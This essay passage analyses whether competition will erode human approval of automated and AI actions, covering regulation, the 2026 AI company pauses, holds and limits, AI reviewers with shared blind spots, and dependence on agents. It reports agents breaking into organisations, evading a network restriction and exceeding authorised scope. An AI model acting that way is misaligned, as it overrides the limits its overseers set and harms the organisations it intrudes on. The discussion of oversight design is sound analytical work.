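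### What selection needs

The argument from speed assumes that organisations that keep human approval will either lose business to those that skip it or start skipping it too. Suppose that companies without approval start with a tenth of the market and grow by 20% a year, while companies with it grow by 10%. Through growth alone, the share held by companies without approval reaches 21% after ten years and 60% after thirty. It would rise much faster if other companies copied them. But a penalty that cut the annual growth of companies without approval by ten percentage points would stop the shift.

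Accidents may not be enough to deter companies from removing human approval. Suppose 5% of the companies without approval collapse each year because of an error a reviewer would have caught. As a group they still grow by about 14% a year, faster than the cautious companies, although 64% of the original companies will have collapsed after 20 years. Competition can therefore favour a policy that ruins most of the companies that adopt it, which is a strong reason not to rely on bankruptcies to make companies cautious.

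The law can stop competition from removing people by requiring every competitor to keep them. Airlines carry two pilots on every passenger jet because regulators require it, so no airline can undercut another by flying without them. Such a rule can keep people in place whether or not they help. Gwern doubts that pilots still make airliners safer, since human error now causes most accidents.

Such rules work best when companies cannot escape them. In one of Critch's stories, countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind as automated companies move elsewhere. An airline that wants to fly to London has to meet British requirements wherever it is based, and a taxi company has to run its cars where the passengers are. A company that sells software can move more easily. Kulveit and colleagues regard compulsory oversight as a stopgap for this reason, and expect more attempts to evade it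 as the profit it prevents grows. But the agreement that made brokers wait for the New York Stock Exchange's floor lasted more than 25 years, so a stopgap can last a long time where regulators control access to a market.

Customers may also reward companies for keeping people involved, as Klarna concluded when it started hiring again. But this protects human approval less reliably than the law does, because customers can reward only what they notice. Even when a person answers the phone, a caller can't tell whether anyone checked her refund.

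### The pauses of 2026

AI companies provided evidence on both sides in 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the argument from speed predicts, since Anthropic withdrew a promise to wait because its rivals might not wait.

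Six months later, two leading companies did pause some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

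In September, after another agent got around a network restriction, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved a model planned for October because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

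While OpenAI paused, Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that OpenAI was nevertheless seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI evidently did not think it had lost its place in the market by pausing. But investors may have expected the pause to be short, and OpenAI may not get the valuation it was seeking.

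These pauses stopped valuable work until people decided it could continue, although nobody was approving the agents' individual actions. They are good evidence that companies can stop despite strong competition, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong, or for long enough to fall seriously behind. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model six days after it restarted its largest training run.

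The February decision and the later pauses are consistent if we consider who would have been harmed by carrying on. Anthropic's old promise covered dangers mostly to other people, while waiting would have hurt Anthropic itself. By August both companies knew of faults in their own systems, and another break-in could have brought them lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the loss L in the break-even rule had become their own. Competition may therefore weaken a company's willingness to protect outsiders more than its willingness to repair a fault that threatens its business, though a handful of decisions by two companies cannot establish this.

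The companies also seemed to want a common limit. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that coordination was necessary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that it was not. An agreement that leaves out a major rival gives the other companies a reason to leave.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The pauses were short interruptions to technical progress. Longer ones are probably possible only if governments or the companies can bind everyone.

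### What can replace approval

Even if organisations that wait lose out to competitors, they can keep some human control without having a person approve every action. Ghanem argues that people must decide what a system is supposed to do, answer for what it does, and be able to stop it, and points out that none of these jobs requires approving individual actions. The main alternatives to case-by-case approval preserve different parts of this control.

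| Arrangement | What people still decide | What it cannot catch | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorised limit | The size and type of action, in advance | A mistake of ordinary size | People set the limit too high, forget to update it or never connect it |
| Holding action | Whether a suspicious action goes ahead | A mistake that does not look suspicious | Nobody is there to end the hold, or the hold does its own damage |
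| Undo window | Whether to reverse an action | A mistake nobody notices in time | The effects have already spread beyond the system |
| Delay imposed on everyone | Possibly every action, if the delay is long enough | A mistake that reviewers also miss | Some competitors are exempt, or the delay is too short for people |

Limits add the least delay of these, almost none. At Citigroup, they blocked most of a huge mistaken order that a trader had approved. But whoever sets a limit has to anticipate the problem. Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt at nine in the morning and the company's software sends it a routine $4,000 deposit at ten. The payment is within every limit, although an employee who had read the news would have stopped it.

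A holding action could catch that payment only if the software had information about the bankruptcy. An undo window could help if somebody noticed the mistake before the money had gone to the supplier's other creditors. A delay that applied to every company would give the employee time to read the news without putting her employer at a disadvantage, but she would still have to connect the news with the payment. Human approval can catch mistakes that all of these arrangements would miss, but only if reviewers have the time and knowledge to check each decision properly.

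Some organisations use a second AI as the reviewer, which is fast and can examine every action. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Ghanem adapts a formula from research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the first system gets a particular case wrong, and t the chance that the reviewer would miss the error. The share of all cases that end in an undetected error is

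average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one system are also hard for the other. If the first system is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer would independently miss an error in 10% of cases, 1% of cases end in an undetected error. If the reviewer misses half of the errors the first system actually makes, 5% do. Two models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, even if different companies sell them.

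Ghanem describes an experiment with 48 versions of the same program, written by AI coding agents with 23 different models. Many versions failed on the same inputs, so their failures were far from independent. Taking a majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. People can also lose their independence if they see the machine's verdict first. Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see it, which takes longer but makes them more likely to catch errors.

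Ordinary software tests do not share a language model's tendencies, so they can justify more autonomy. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws without human help. But a test can check only what somebody has written down, and people can leave out a great deal, as they did with the database that passed all its tests without storing anything.

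### How British banks can hold a payment

British payments show how a holding action can work in a field where most customers expect speed. Bank transfers between British accounts usually take seconds, which also helps criminals who persuade people to send them money. A criminal might pretend to be the victim's bank and ask her to move her savings to a "safe account", then move the money through several other accounts before she realises what has happened.

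The victim has approved the payment herself, often after reading a warning. Requiring her to approve it again might not help, because the criminal may still be on the phone telling her what to press. She needs time away from the caller and a conversation with somebody else.

Banks previously had until the end of the next business day to complete or refuse such a payment. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed them up to 72 hours more if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. This applies to payments in pounds within the United Kingdom.

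Suppose that a customer tries to send £9,000 on a Friday morning.

1. The bank's software flags the payment within seconds and stops it from leaving.
2. The bank has until the end of Monday, the next business day, to establish reasonable grounds for suspicion. Otherwise it has to complete or refuse the payment by then.
3. If it has those grounds, it must tell the customer about the delay, explain the reason and say what it needs from her, unless the law forbids it to tell her.
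4. An employee can then speak to her, contact the police or ask the receiving bank about the account.
5. The bank has to decide by the end of Thursday, the fourth business day after the order. It may not keep the money waiting longer than it needs to decide.

Only business days count toward the 72 hours, so a payment made on Friday can wait almost a week. The bank has to pay any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay. This discourages careless holds, but it may not cover every loss. For example, a buyer who misses the deadline for a house purchase could lose the house.

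The rule allows banks to hold payments but does not require them to, so a bank could try to attract customers by holding fewer. However, banks have a reason not to, because since 7 October 2024 another rule has required them to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally.

For the £9,000 payment, the sending bank's share would be about £4,500. If a hold persuades half of victims to cancel, each hold on a fraudulent payment saves the bank £2,250 on average. If each hold costs £60 in staff time and annoyed customers, the bank saves money overall when at least one in 37 held payments is fraudulent. If the bank had no duty to reimburse victims, holds would save it almost nothing, however much they saved customers. The law may still require stronger evidence of fraud than a one-in-37 chance before the bank can use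 the extra time.

A hold cannot catch a payment that looks normal, and some victims lie to their bank because the criminal has told them to. Criminals can also ask for payments that the rule does not cover, such as transfers abroad. It would be hard to tell from total fraud losses how well the holds work, because the duty to reimburse began only 23 days before the holds did and gave banks a reason to improve all their other checks at the same time.

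Even so, the case shows that an arrangement can preserve human control at a competitive speed. Almost all payments still go through in seconds, and people review only the few that software flags. This works because the money stays in the bank during the hold, the law gives every bank the same power to hold payments, and liability makes missed fraud expensive.

### What trading had that other fields lack

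Stock markets suffered little lasting damage from their automated failures. Prices recovered within minutes in May 2010, and the market kept working after Knight's losses. Other fields lack some or all of the conditions that limited the damage.

| Field | A common warning signal | Somebody who can stop everyone | Actions that can be cancelled | Losses mostly in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Yes, the price | Yes | Often | Yes |
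| British bank transfers | No | Not usually, as each bank holds its own payments | Rarely, once the money has moved on | Yes |
| Computer intrusions | No | No | Machines can be restored, but stolen data can't be recalled | Not at a hospital |
| Driverless taxis | Partly, when many cars stop | The operator, for its own cars | No | No |
| War | No | No | No | No |

Everyone in a market sees the same share price at almost the same time. The exchange that paused trading for five seconds in 2010 did not have to understand why prices were falling. A security team has no comparable number to tell an attack from a busy night, and an army often tries to hide the information its opponent would need to judge whether a clash was accidental.

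Shares also trade on exchanges that regulators can order to stop. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing like the circuit breakers that halt trading in a share. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes that armed forces learn from these breakers before AI systems escalate a conflict by mistake. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, reports that he also considers circuit breakers vital and thinks a complete ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic.

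A stock exchange can stop buyers and sellers together, but an army that stops alone may let the enemy advance. For a joint pause, both sides would have to agree on what triggers it and trust that the other's weapons had stopped. A government can set some limits without an agreement, such as barring automated systems from launching nuclear weapons or firing across a border, and keep them whatever its opponent does. These limits would not end a flash war, but they could prevent the worst kinds of escalation.

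Trading is also an extreme example of the pressure to automate. A trader who reaches an out-of-date price a few microseconds late can lose the whole trade, but few other decisions depend on such short delays. Even military competition may depend less on reaction time than the comparison with trading suggests, since Rodriguez reports that AI makes up only about 1% of the American defence budget, and that Scharre thinks the contest with China is about which organisation can adopt the technology well. An air defence system may have only seconds to react to a missile, but officers planning an attack can take hours or days.

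Trading is therefore close to the worst case for the speed of competition and the best case for recovering from failure. Its history does not show that people will lose control everywhere, or that other fields can safely wait until after the first serious accidents to add limits, as exchanges did.

### Can fast systems remain low-stakes?

A faster system can stay low-stakes if something limits the total damage it can do before people correct an error, not just the damage from each action. If a shop limits automatic refunds to $5,000 a day, a fault costs at most $5,000 on the first day, whether the software issues ten refunds an hour or 10,000.

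Such limits work for harms that software can count, such as money spent, files deleted or customer records sent out. They do not work if a single action can be disastrous or if the software cannot recognise the harm. A support agent that gives wrong medical advice may stay within every limit on refunds, messages and data. More speed makes that agent more dangerous. A person has to approve the advice in advance, check it in each case or keep the agent away from medical questions.

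A system can also pose little risk to each company that uses it but a large risk to all of them combined. If 1,000 shops use the same faulty model and each loses at most $5,000 on the first day, together they can lose $5 million. The supplier can reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages. The shops cannot reduce it alone, because none of them sees the others' losses.

The hardest condition to keep is people's ability to correct mistakes. Suppose a manufacturer lets agents do all its purchasing, with a cap of $5,000 a day on unusual orders. In the first year, its former buyers can take over within a day if something goes wrong, so a fault costs about $5,000. Five years later, the buyers have left, and the company needs three weeks to find a replacement. It cannot switch the agents off in the meantime because the factory would run out of parts. The same fault can now cost $105,000, although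 the agents are no faster and the cap has not changed.

A company can remain formally in charge of agents it can no longer do without. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same dependence on a larger scale, across whole societies. A company can test for it by switching its agents off for a day and having its staff do the work. If the factory stops, the agents are no longer low-stakes, even if each of their actions was small and correct.
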